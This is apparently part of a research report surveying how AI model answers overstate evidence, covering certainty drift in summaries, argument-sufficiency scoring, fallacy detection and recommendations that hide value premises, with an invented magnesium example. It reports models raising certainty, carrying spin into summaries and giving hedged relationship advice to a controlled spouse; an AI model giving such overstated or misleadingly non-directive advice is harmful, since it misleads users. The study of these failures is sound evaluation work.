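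These figures measure how far a summary departs from its source, which isn't quite the same as overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. Changing "was effective" to "is effective" counts as overgeneralising even if dozens of large trials support the change. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the paper shows only that those conclusions were broader than the originals.

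### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on current models with the same abstracts. The closest later test is by Belem and colleagues, who measured changes in certainty instead of scope. They gave five models 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each one, rewrote the findings as *New York Times* reporting, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

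| Model | Findings paraphrased | Findings as news | Radiology paraphrased | Radiology simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1, a small version | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The percentages are the share of outputs in which certainty rose or fell, even slightly. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average rate of change, and it also produced the most broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

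Small shifts in certainty can build up when models rewrite each other's text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters for research systems in which one agent summarises a page and another rewrites the summary.

The two studies differ on what helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, effectively the same setting, increased changes in certainty. In their tests, prompts reduced those changes but did not eliminate them. The studies used different models and measured different kinds of overstatement, so advice that limits one kind may not limit the other.

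### When the source also overstates

A summary can match a paper's abstract and still overstate the study's findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly different sections of papers in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. The social science and humanities journals showed little difference between sections. Thelwall used one model and did not compare its ratings with people's, because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret the text.

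An assistant that reads only a paper's abstract will tend to repeat any exaggeration in it, and being able to recognise exaggeration may not prevent this. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested models on spin, which is writing that makes a trial's results look better than they are. The models could detect spin in cancer abstracts when asked, but they still carried it over into plain-language summaries. To detect spin in the summaries, a program would have to compare them with the trials' methods and results instead of the abstracts.

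## Judging whether the reasons given are enough for the conclusion

An answer can have good support for each of its reasons and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Suppose an assistant writes, "In a trial of 48 older adults with insomnia, magnesium improved sleep scores by about 2 points out of 21 more than placebo did. Many older people sleep badly. So you should take magnesium every night." With suitable sources, the first two sentences would pass a citation check, and neither overstates its evidence, but together they don't give enough reason for the third. Researchers in computational argumentation, who write programs that analyse arguments, were studying faults like this well before chatbots became common.

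### The parts of an argument

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way of breaking arguments into parts. Five of them are useful here.

| Part | What it does | In the magnesium answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | You should take magnesium every night |
| Grounds | Give the facts behind it | The trial result, and how common bad sleep is |
| Warrant | Links the facts to the conclusion | Unstated: what helped in this trial is worth taking nightly |
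| Qualifier | Shows how firm the conclusion is | None, though "probably" would be one |
| Rebuttal | Names cases where the conclusion fails | None, though "unless you have kidney disease" would be one |

A citation checker tests the grounds and a rating of assertion strength covers the qualifier, but neither tests the warrant, the assumption linking the grounds to the claim, which the assistant left unstated. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), which describes a program that turns written arguments into graphs, notes that people often leave out key premises. They omit some because they seem too obvious to state, and others because they would rather not have them examined.

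One solution is to make a model write the missing premises. *ReviewScore* (2025) does this for criticisms in peer reviews. A language model rewrites each criticism as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. A solver, ordinary software for checking logic, tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model gets that feedback and tries again.

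This process makes every argument valid, even bad ones, because the model can add whatever premise is needed. For the magnesium answer, it might add "Everyone should take nightly anything that improved sleep in one trial". The gap in the reasoning is then a doubtful statement that a reader can see and dispute, and that a checker can reject. But the model can also add a premise so extreme that a fair argument looks foolish, or so mild that a poor one looks sound.

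### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) combined earlier theories into 15 dimensions of argument quality. One is overall quality, three are broad dimensions, and the other 11 are components of those three.

| Quality | Question | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Do the reasons justify the conclusion? | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
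| Effectiveness | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Does it help to settle the issue in a way the audience accepts? | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, answers to foreseeable objections |

Cogency, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, matters most for detecting overstatement. A premise is acceptable if it is rational to believe it, which is roughly what citation checks and evidence grades test. It is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. "Magnesium is a mineral" is acceptable but irrelevant to whether anyone should take it. The premises are sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion, which is a looser standard than logical proof. Ten large trials can't guarantee that magnesium will help the next patient,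 but they may give enough reason to expect it.

Effectiveness needs its own score because how well an argument persuades people doesn't always match how good it is. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three people rate 304 arguments from debate websites, and the ratings for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. This may overstate how well a program could judge cogency by measuring persuasiveness. The same people gave both ratings, so their general impression of a text may have influenced both. Careless writing and careless reasoning probably also go together in debate posts. A language model writes fluently whether or not its reasoning is sound, so the correlation could be much weaker for an assistant's answers.

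People also disagree about what is persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people shown the same pair of arguments chose the same one as more persuasive only 56% of the time. A model judge matched the majority's choice 72% of the time. On average, about 65% of annotators were in the majority, so the judge matched it slightly more often than a typical annotator did. These figures don't show whether the preferred arguments were sound.

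### Classifying arguments as sufficient or not

Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, built an early program to judge whether an argument's reasons are sufficient for its conclusion. They had people label 1,029 paragraphs from student essays, each treated as one argument, as sufficient or insufficient. About a third were labeled insufficient. In one of these, the student claimed that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries people visit, but cited only damage to Australia's Great Barrier Reef as support.

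The best program, a small neural network, judged 84% of the arguments correctly. Calling every argument sufficient would have been right 66% of the time, and pairs of people agreed 91% of the time. The network caught 78% of the insufficient arguments, and 76% of the arguments it flagged as insufficient really were. If only a tenth of the arguments were insufficient and the network's error rates stayed the same, about 41% of those it flagged would be insufficient.

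The network seems to have relied partly on vocabulary. Of the 41 sufficient arguments it consistently misjudged, 35 contained examples, signalled by words like "instance". In the essays, words such as "my" and "friend" were also strong clues to the label, because students often generalised from personal experience. Assistants rarely argue from a friend's experience, so a classifier trained on these essays might miss the mistakes that assistants typically make. Three of the 28 insufficient arguments that the network always missed cited numbers or studies, as assistants often do.

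The human annotators tended to overlook the word "can" and label arguments insufficient when they were sufficient. One student wrote that watching television too often "can have a negative effect on communication abilities" and gave a single example, which is enough for a claim about what can happen. This mistake is especially relevant to overstatement, because "Magnesium can improve sleep" needs far less evidence than "Magnesium improves sleep". It is another reason to keep the original sentence beside each extracted claim.

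### Generating the conclusion that the premises justify

Another method is to hide the conclusion and have a model write one from the premises. If the premises are sufficient, the generated conclusion should resemble the original. Given only the magnesium trial, a careful model might write "Magnesium may slightly improve sleep in older adults with insomnia". Comparing this with "You should take magnesium every night" shows that the assistant widened the scope, dropped the hedge and added advice.

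*Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, whose abstract appears as a sample document in *UniFAR* (2026), tested this idea. Its best program had an F1 of 0.885, on par with human experts. People rated the generated conclusions as good, but adding them barely improved the program's judgments. The language model could apparently learn to judge sufficiency about as well from the original argument alone.

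The method may still help explain a verdict, because it gives the writer a more cautious sentence. But a model that overgeneralises will write a conclusion that is too strong, which may then match the assistant's overstatement. The summaries Peters and Chin-Yee studied suggest this is a danger, at least with older models.

### Ranking arguments by comparing pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to give each a score. A Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives every argument a positive strength, written γ (gamma), and assumes that:

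chance that argument i beats argument j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose judges compare arguments A and B 30 times and prefer A 20 times. They also compare B and C 30 times and prefer B 20 times. A must then be twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the results. Nobody compared A with C, but the model predicts that A would win 4 / (4 + 1), or 80% of the time. When there are more arguments and no set of strengths fits the results exactly, software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

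Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. The model therefore can't show whether any argument is good enough. If all three arguments recommend magnesium based on one small trial, the best-written one may rank first even though none justifies its conclusion. A developer could add reference arguments that experts consider just sufficient and see which answers rank below them.

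*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 13,952 pairs of debate arguments. Crowdworkers had already judged the pairs separately for logic, rhetoric and contribution to the debate. The best model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and three worked examples in its prompt, gave the same answer as the crowdworker ("A", "B" or "tie") 53% of the time. Random answers matched 36% of the time, and always giving the most common answer matched 47%.

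The paper reports a kappa of 0.493 for the Llama model and calls this moderate agreement, but that seems too high. On logic, the paper reports a kappa of 0.44 for the baseline that always gives the same answer, although Cohen's kappa for such a baseline is zero by definition. If chance agreement is the 36% that random answers achieved, the Llama model's kappa is about 0.27.

The Bradley-Terry rankings are more encouraging, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between the Llama model's ranking and the crowdworkers', compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Since only one crowdworker judged each pair, we can't tell how closely a second person would have agreed with the first. The model's correlations were almost identical for logic, rhetoric and contribution to the debate, at 0.46 to 0.49. The model may have judged all three equally well, or the model and the crowdworkers may each have formed one general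 impression and used it for all three.

### Looking for fallacies

A fallacy is a recognised pattern of bad reasoning. Two common fallacies closely match kinds of overstatement. A faulty generalisation claims too wide a scope, and a false cause treats a correlation or a sequence of events as causation. A writer can learn what to fix from an identified fallacy, but not from a low score for quality.

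In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) tried to improve fallacy detection by giving models more context. GPT-3.5 first wrote a counterargument to the text, explained the text's reasoning and stated its goal. The program turned each of these three outputs into a question about the text. The model then classified the text using each question separately, and a final prompt listed all three questions in order of the model's confidence. The table shows GPT-4's F1, averaged over the types of fallacy in each collection.

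| Collection | Plain prompt | With ranked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Political news | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| General dialogue | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Educational examples | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Covid-19 posts and news | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Climate news | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The questions helped a lot on three collections and hardly at all on political news. The Covid-19 result is very uncertain, because that collection has only 154 examples and the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 14. The educational collection has no label for "no fallacy", so it can't show how often a model finds fallacies in sound arguments. GPT-4 is also obsolete, and the questions may help newer models less.

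An argument with no recognised fallacy can still be bad. Stab and Gurevych mention a list of 61 types of fallacy and point out that nobody knows whether such lists are complete.

### Asking critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument and gave each one a set of critical questions. For an appeal to an expert, these include whether the expert works in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. A program can have a model write questions for a particular answer and then check whether the answer deals with them. For the magnesium advice, it might ask:

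- Is the person asking similar to the people in the trial?
- Does taking magnesium every night cause any harm?
- Would another treatment work better?

The answer deals with none of these questions, so they show what is missing. It is hard to know when to stop, because a model can always generate another question. Wachsmuth and colleagues require an argument to address only the objections that its author could have anticipated. Even by that standard, only one of their 304 debate texts got the top mark from a majority of the raters. A program that failed every answer that left a question open would fail almost all of them. It would be more useful to flag only the questions whose answers could change the conclusion.

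In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the questions based on counterarguments also helped less than those based on explanations. Looking for objections may therefore be a weaker way to find bad reasoning than asking how the reasoning works, though those tests measured only how well models named fallacies.

### ArgBench

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks covering five skills. The table shows each model's best F1 from three styles of prompt for four of the skills. It leaves out the fifth, generating arguments, which is scored differently. The last column is a rough estimate of the F1 from random guessing, based on the number of possible labels in each task. The estimate assumes that all labels are equally common and gives a score of zero to tasks that require marking exact passages.

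| Skill | Example of a task | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Find the premises in a text | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Perspective | Decide whether a conclusion is for or against | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Quality | Rate an argument low, medium or high | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning | Name the fallacy | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Ajjour and colleagues conclude that judging quality seems to be the hardest skill for language models. They base this partly on how little larger models and better prompts helped. Some smaller models scored lower on reasoning, but several reasoning tasks have many more labels to choose from. Comparing the scores with guessing supports the conclusion, since GPT-4.1 beat guessing by about 0.3 on the other three skills but by only 0.07 on quality.

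The results for another model, Qwen3-32B, show how little some of the quality scores mean. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it ran out of space before answering 76% of the quality questions, so they filled in random labels for those. It scored 0.430 with that prompt, higher than the 0.394 and 0.422 it got with the others.

The nine quality tasks cover much more than sufficiency, including how controversial a comment is and whether a claim needs rewriting. A model could do badly on those and still be good at comparing evidence with a conclusion. On the debate arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues rated, GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 without extra training, against about 0.33 for guessing. The best open model after extra training scored 0.56.

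Models did much better when someone had already written out the warrant, the unstated assumption that links the reasons to the conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 at choosing which of two warrants fits an argument, where guessing would score about 0.5. But the best score among three models for finding and naming fallacies in election debates was 0.13. This suggests that a judge might do better if it were given possible warrants for the magnesium advice than if it were only asked to rate the argument.

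Ajjour and colleagues tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models may reason much better, but they would still have to match noisy human labels to score well.

### When people disagree about quality

Before rating the debate arguments, Wachsmuth and colleagues had seven of the paper's authors rate 20 comments on all 15 dimensions. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They then rewrote the guidelines and chose three annotators for the main study. On sufficiency, the two who agreed most had an alpha of 0.44, and all three gave the same rating to only 37% of the arguments.

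Stab and Gurevych's annotators agreed much more closely on sufficiency, with an alpha of 0.77. They had joint training sessions and answered a yes-or-no question about one kind of text, whereas Wachsmuth and colleagues used a three-point scale and asked for 15 ratings. But when Stab and Gurevych tried the same approach with other standards, kappa was only 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability. Violations of those two standards were rare, which tends to lower kappa.

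Models often agree with each other, but that doesn't by itself make them a good substitute for human raters who disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people and three model judges rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models had an alpha of 0.41 with each other, compared with 0.09 among the people. But each model's correlation with the average human rating was between 0.16 and 0.33. Nearly all the human ratings were at the top of the scale, which makes the human alpha partly misleading and a high correlation hard to achieve.

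Ocampo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the debate rankings of Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but neither model's correlation with the crowdworkers was above 0.48. As with citation checks, agreement between models doesn't show that the models are right.

How closely model judges agree with people depends on the question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people rated answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. It is therefore probably better to ask a judge "Is one trial of 48 people enough to recommend this to everyone?" than "How good is this argument?"

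### From short debate arguments to long answers

The arguments Stab and Gurevych studied averaged four or five sentences, and fewer than 5% of the paragraphs contained more than one argument. A long answer from an assistant may contain dozens of arguments, with a conclusion at the top and its reasons several paragraphs later. A program has to match each conclusion with its reasons before it can judge whether they are enough. Stahl, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ArgInstruct*, note that argument tasks depend on context, such as whether a text is a newspaper article or a social media post. Results from debate websites may therefore not apply to medical advice.

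Longer texts are hard for people too. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) tested AI tutors in conversations of about 700 words, which human annotators struggled to label. The annotators' agreement was over 97%, but only after they had resolved their conflicting labels. A model judge matched the final labels at least 80% of the time, but its task was to find faults in the tutoring, not to judge whether arguments were sufficient.

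A program could split a long answer into arguments instead of single claims, keeping each conclusion in its original wording next to its reasons. It would also have to search the rest of the answer for qualifications. For example, an answer might recommend magnesium in one paragraph and include "Ask your doctor first if you have kidney disease" in the last. A judge that had read only the paragraph with the recommendation would unfairly mark the advice as having no exceptions.

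Judging each argument separately can also miss a weak chain of reasoning. Suppose an answer concludes that magnesium prevents falls in older people because magnesium improves sleep scores, better scores mean better rest, and better rest prevents falls. If each of these three links has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 73%. A judge might reasonably accept every link, but the answer would still overstate its case if it presented the conclusion as 90% certain.

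## Scoring recommendations and conclusions that depend on values

The boldest sentence in the magnesium answer is "You should take it every night." Better evidence about sleep would not be enough to justify it, because even a perfect trial could only show what happens to people who take magnesium. Whether someone should take it also depends on how much they want better sleep, what they would put up with to get it, and what else they could try.

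*The Specification Trap* (2025) summarises the philosopher David Hume's 1739 point that factual premises alone can't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. An argument for such a conclusion also needs a value premise, an assumption about what matters and how much, which further facts can't supply. For the magnesium advice, that premise might be "A small improvement in sleep is worth the cost and bother of a nightly pill".

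Advice still depends on evidence. If magnesium had no effect on sleep, people who wanted it only to sleep better would have no reason to take it, however much they valued sleep. Once people have said what they want, the facts can largely determine which option suits them best.

A program that applied Hume's point would flag almost every recommendation. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), language models attacked each other's philosophical positions and another model judged the attacks. The judge upheld Hume's is-ought objection in nearly every case. In one ruling, it accepted that an explicit value premise could make the argument valid, but rejected the argument because nobody had defended the premise. An objection that nearly always succeeds can't separate good advice from bad, though the paper treats it as an impartial check on every side. When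 scoring an assistant's answer, it is more useful to check whether the user would accept the value premise.

A judge can also mistake a description of someone's value judgment for a value judgment. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a model that wrongly endorsed a criticism that a premise already contained an "ought", when the premise apparently only described someone's belief about what ought to be done. Similarly, "Many websites say you should take magnesium" is a factual claim about websites.

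### Taking the magnesium advice apart

| Part | What the answer provides | What the advice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | "Magnesium improves sleep" and "It is safe for everyone" | The likely benefit and harms for the person asking |
| Value premise | Nothing | That the benefit is worth the cost, effort and risk |
| Alternatives | Nothing | A comparison with doing nothing and with other treatments |
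| Directive force | "Should" and "every night" | Wording that fits how clearly magnesium is the best choice |

A citation checker can test only the first row. The trial compared magnesium with a placebo, so even a large benefit would not show that magnesium works better than, say, therapy for insomnia.

Researchers have had a scale for directive force since Sumner and colleagues' work on press releases. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) describes its four levels, from lowest to highest: no advice; implicit advice, such as "Drinking wine is harmful because it causes cancer"; explicit advice addressed to someone other than the public, such as a call for governments to warn their citizens; and explicit advice addressed directly to the public. "You should take it every night" belongs at the highest level, and "It is safe for everyone" could count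 as implicit advice.

The word "should" is an unreliable sign of strong advice. *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023) lists mistakes by early ChatGPT models. In one, a model mistook the statement that workplace health promotion "should be an important topic for future research" for strong advice, when the correct label was weaker.

### How the recommendation changes with the weights

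A simple calculation shows how people who agree on every fact can need different advice. All the numbers here are invented except the trial's 2.1-point benefit.

net value = (weight on sleep × points gained on the sleep scale) − (weight on burden × burden)

Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice, so the weight on burden can stay at 1. Suppose magnesium adds 2.1 points and has a burden of 3, which covers cost, side effects and the inconvenience of taking a pill every night. A course of therapy adds 5 points but has a burden of 12, and doing nothing scores 0.

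| Weight on sleep | Do nothing | Magnesium | Therapy | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −7 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −2 | Magnesium |
| 4 | 0 | 5.4 | 8 | Therapy |

Magnesium is better than doing nothing when the weight on sleep is above about 1.4, and therapy is better than magnesium above about 3.1. Someone with a weight of 4 who had never heard of therapy would choose magnesium, so a recommendation has to consider alternatives.

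The evidence matters as much as the weights. For the person with a weight of 2, magnesium is worth taking only if it adds more than 1.5 points. The trial's interval runs from 0.3 to 3.9 points, which gives a net value anywhere from −2.4 to 4.8. If magnesium added nothing, its net value would be −3 at every weight, so it would not be worth taking however much someone valued sleep.

### How GRADE separates evidence from advice

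GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional (or weak) when the balance is less clear. For an individual patient, the main considerations are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and the patient's values. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity matter more for decisions about populations. People making a recommendation should also state the values they assumed.

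According to the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline*, all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so the doctor should help each patient reach a choice that reflects their own values. In the invented calculation, a strong recommendation for magnesium would require nearly everyone's weight on sleep to fall between 1.4 and 3.1.

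High certainty in the evidence doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation. In the *GRADE Handbook* (2013), Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced, inoperable lung cancer. High-quality evidence shows that adding chemotherapy extends life by a few months on average, but it also brings harms and burdens. Patients would differ on whether the extra months are worth these, so a panel may make only a weak recommendation. An assistant that told every such patient "You should have chemotherapy" would be recommending it too strongly, even if it described the evidence correctly.

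Some guidelines use fixed wording for each strength of recommendation. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "Clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "Clinicians can consider" marks a conditional one. A program could therefore detect when an assistant changes "can consider" to "should", even if the assistant reports the evidence accurately.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

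Guyatt advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) lists the five exceptions that GRADE accepts, with an example of each.

| Situation | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| The patient could die, and a treatment might help | Use a more toxic drug that may save lives in a severe fungal infection |
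| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Avoid injecting anaesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery |
| The options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Use antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach removal for a lymphoma linked to bacteria |
| The options are equally good with high certainty, and one may be riskier or cost more | Don't give thyroid hormones for a mildly underactive thyroid |
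| The benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic | Don't combine two kinds of blood-thinning drug in chronic heart disease |

MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, explains that in all these situations the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Nightly magnesium for insomnia doesn't obviously fit any of them.

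Real guidelines often make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, collected 7,582 recommendations that 23 US medical societies published from 2019 to 2023. Of the 2,303 strong ones, 73% had evidence rated below strong. That figure overstates the problem because it includes 772 recommendations with moderate evidence, which GRADE allows. The other 918, or 40% of the strong recommendations, had weak, very weak or unrated evidence. The study counts a weak recommendation on strong evidence as a match, so it can't show how often guidelines are too cautious.

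Yao and colleagues also checked whether such mismatches were justified. In American guidelines on heart disease and cancer, they found 354 strong recommendations with low-quality evidence, about 85% of which recommended doing something rather than avoiding it. Only 66 of the 354 (19%) fitted one of the five situations that justify such a mismatch. Two reviewers made these judgements separately and agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.81.

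*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of Irish national guidelines, found a much higher share. Of 96 strong recommendations with low-certainty, very low-certainty or no evidence, 57 fitted one of the situations, and in 36 of those the patient's life was at risk. Several of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, which probably explains much of the difference.

A recommendation that fits none of the situations can still be good advice. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient, and few people would want a trial before accepting that advice.

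These mismatches limit how far a scorer can rely on guidelines. An assistant that copies "should" from a guideline will pass a citation check, and its advice will be as strong as the guideline's, even if the evidence doesn't support a recommendation that strong. A scorer needs the guideline's certainty rating as well as its recommendation, and some explanation of any mismatch between them.

### What a scorer could check

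Suppose the assistant had written: "If you'd take a nightly pill to sleep slightly better, magnesium may be worth trying. In one small trial, it helped people over 65 with insomnia by about 2 points on a 21-point scale. I have no safety results from that trial, so I'd check with a doctor first. You could also try therapy for insomnia." A scorer could ask five questions about each version.

| Question | Original answer | Rewritten answer |
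|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the factual premises? | No: the safety claim has no support | Yes |
| Does it state the value premise? | No | Yes: slightly better sleep is worth a nightly pill |
| Does the advice depend on what the person wants? | No | Yes |
| Does it name serious alternatives? | No | Yes |
| Does the tone push harder than the reasons justify? | Yes | No |

An answer can easily satisfy some of these questions without giving better advice. "If you want to sleep better, you should take magnesium every night" is conditional on an aim, but almost everyone who asks about sleep has that aim, and the sentence leaves out cost, harm and alternatives. Deciding which alternatives are serious also requires medical knowledge that may be missing from both the answer and its sources.

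An answer can mention a person's values without using them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with two patient cases, one in cancer care and one in heart care. Each model received both cases with no stated preferences and then with 12 different statements from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

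All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper reports this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, which seems to be a mistake, because its own index gives 13% to 27%. The ratings sometimes moved the wrong way. When a patient's preferences should have made treatment more or less aggressive, Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the expected direction 62.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so every time.

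When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering, its average shift shrank slightly. Making it score each treatment against those values increased the shift, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

This is a pilot study with one run per condition, and nobody knows how large the shifts should have been, since some treatments are right for almost any patient, whatever they prefer. But the design would make a useful test for a scorer's third question. A developer could change only the user's stated aims and see whether the advice changes, instead of looking for a promise to respect them.

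### Comparing models' advice with guidelines and experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested models on recommendations from the American Heart Association. GPT-4o-mini was right 94% of the time, and its mistakes were concentrated where the guidelines had weaker evidence. Its average ratings of recommendation strength were highest, above 4.0, for treatments that doctors clearly should or should not use. This suggests that models could be useful for rating strength, but a model that rates strength correctly may still write "should" too often in its own advice.

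Expert panels' votes can also show when a model hides disagreement. In *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave models 139 questions that an international panel had voted on. DeepSeek-V3's most common answer matched the panel's on 63% of them, and the two other models in the main comparison did about as well.

The researchers asked each question at least five times and count DeepSeek-V3's consistency as a strength. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 109 questions, but the panel had a majority that large on only 25. Asking one model five times is more like asking one doctor five times than polling a panel, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a patient who asked DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly would get little sign that experts were divided, which good advice would mention when the vote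 was close.

### Measuring directive and moralising language

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a model judge to score advice 1 if it is an optional suggestion, such as "you could", and 0 if it is a verdict or command. The judge must quote the phrase that decided the score and ignore how warm the advice sounds. It would correctly score "You should take it every night" as a command, but the score depends only on wording, so it can't show whether a command is justified.

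*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted words of obligation, such as "should", "must" and "have to", in answers from people and from 11 models to requests for advice and moral judgement. People used these words about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while the models used them 13 to 34 times.

However, the models' answers were longer, averaging about 345 words compared with about 124 for the human answers. The rates therefore work out to roughly 0.4 to 1.2 obligation words per model answer and 0.6 per human answer, so a reader might find as many instructions in a model's answer as in a person's. The count also misses plain commands such as "Take it every night", and Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the same word can serve different functions in different sentences.

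van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, used word lists to compare four low-cost models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. One measure, the leave ratio, is higher when advice favours leaving a partner over staying. It was 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. On 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, the ratios were 0.64 for Reddit and 0.39 for the models, so the models were holding back even when they recognised a problem.

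The gap was larger on 153 posts where at least 70% of comments used language about leaving, with the top comments scoring 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. Part of this increase comes from van Nuenen selecting posts for their comments about leaving, which is bound to raise the Reddit score. The models' scores rose too, so their advice did respond to the situation.

Two people also compared 50 pairs of answers, and when both saw a clear difference they almost always agreed on its direction. But this measures their agreement with each other, not with the word lists.

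Moralising is harder to detect because it combines a moral value with a demand. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tested five models on German speeches, news articles and other texts. Of 150 passages, the models labelled 59% as moralising, experts 38%, and student assistants 23% to 24%. Many of the false alarms came from neutral uses of words such as "duty" and "responsibility".

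The models restated the demand in a passage well, with an average human rating of 4.27 out of 5, but were poor at marking the words that expressed the moral value, with an F1 of at most 0.22. Some of those marking errors were only about where a phrase began or ended. These results suggest that a scorer of advice may find the instruction much more easily than the value behind it. The value premise in the magnesium answer would be even harder to find, because it is unstated and is not a moral one.

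Nobody appears to have validated a program that detects unsupported recommendations in assistants' answers. Validating one would require people to label the value premises, the alternatives and how strongly the advice is worded in real answers, and then judge whether the reasons justified the advice. *Position* (2026) describes a related gap in tests of moral reasoning. Researchers lack good tests of whether a model can apply a moral principle correctly to a case, which it may be unable to do even if it can predict people's moral judgements.

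### Should an assistant give a clear recommendation?

Van Nuenen argues that non-directive advice isn't neutral, though removing every "should" from an assistant's answers would avoid some overstatement. One woman wrote on Reddit that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning how to leave. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation and couples counselling, which assumes that she will stay and makes her responsible for fixing the relationship. An even-handed list of options can also mislead when almost every informed person would choose the same one.

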